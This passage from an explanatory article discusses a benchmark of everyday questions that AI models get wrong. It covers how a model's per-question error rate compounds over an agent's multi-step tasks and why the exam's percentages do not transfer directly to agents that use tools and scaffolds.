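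Future versions are likely to have the same selection effect. Google is running a public competition until 15 December for everyday questions that current models get wrong, and the winning entries may go into later versions of the exam. Scores could then fall on a new version because it tests newly discovered weaknesses, rather than because models have become worse.

### From single questions to an agent's steps

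An agent's work often includes steps like these, such as counting the rows in a table, reading a label in a screenshot or writing a date in a required format. Rojas warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy on a single try could fail most multi-step tasks if the errors compound. At 97%, it would fail most tasks longer than about 23 steps, provided that every error is fatal and the steps are as difficult as the exam's questions.

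Because the errors are concentrated, the chance of finishing a task without a mistake depends on how varied the steps are. Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra had a 16-step task, with each step as hard as a prompt from the exam. If each step came from a different family chosen at random, the chance of getting all 16 right would be 0.978^16, or 70%. If the steps were four rounds of the four prompts in one family, the chance would be 92%, even though the average error rate is the same. Varied steps are more likely to include something the agent is weak at, while repetitive work usually avoids its weak spots but goes badly when it depends on one.

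When a process repeats the same kind of step, a trial run can reveal whether the agent has trouble with it. A few successful trials are much less informative when the agent's next task may require a skill that those trials didn't test.

Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* reports a similar gap for agents, but the exam's percentages can't be applied to them. Kelly and colleagues limited the exam to single questions so the results would reflect the model rather than its tools or scaffold. Tools and scaffolds can both change the error rate greatly. An agent can run a program to count letters, or read the text of a web page instead of a screenshot. It may also notice a wrong step when the next one fails, whereas a model can't revise its answers in the exam.

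Other differences make an agent's work harder. Each attempt at an exam question starts with a fresh context, so earlier errors can't affect later answers as they did in the running-sum task. The model also doesn't have to decide what to do next or remember an instruction from an hour earlier, so even a perfect family score would leave an agent's planning and memory untested.
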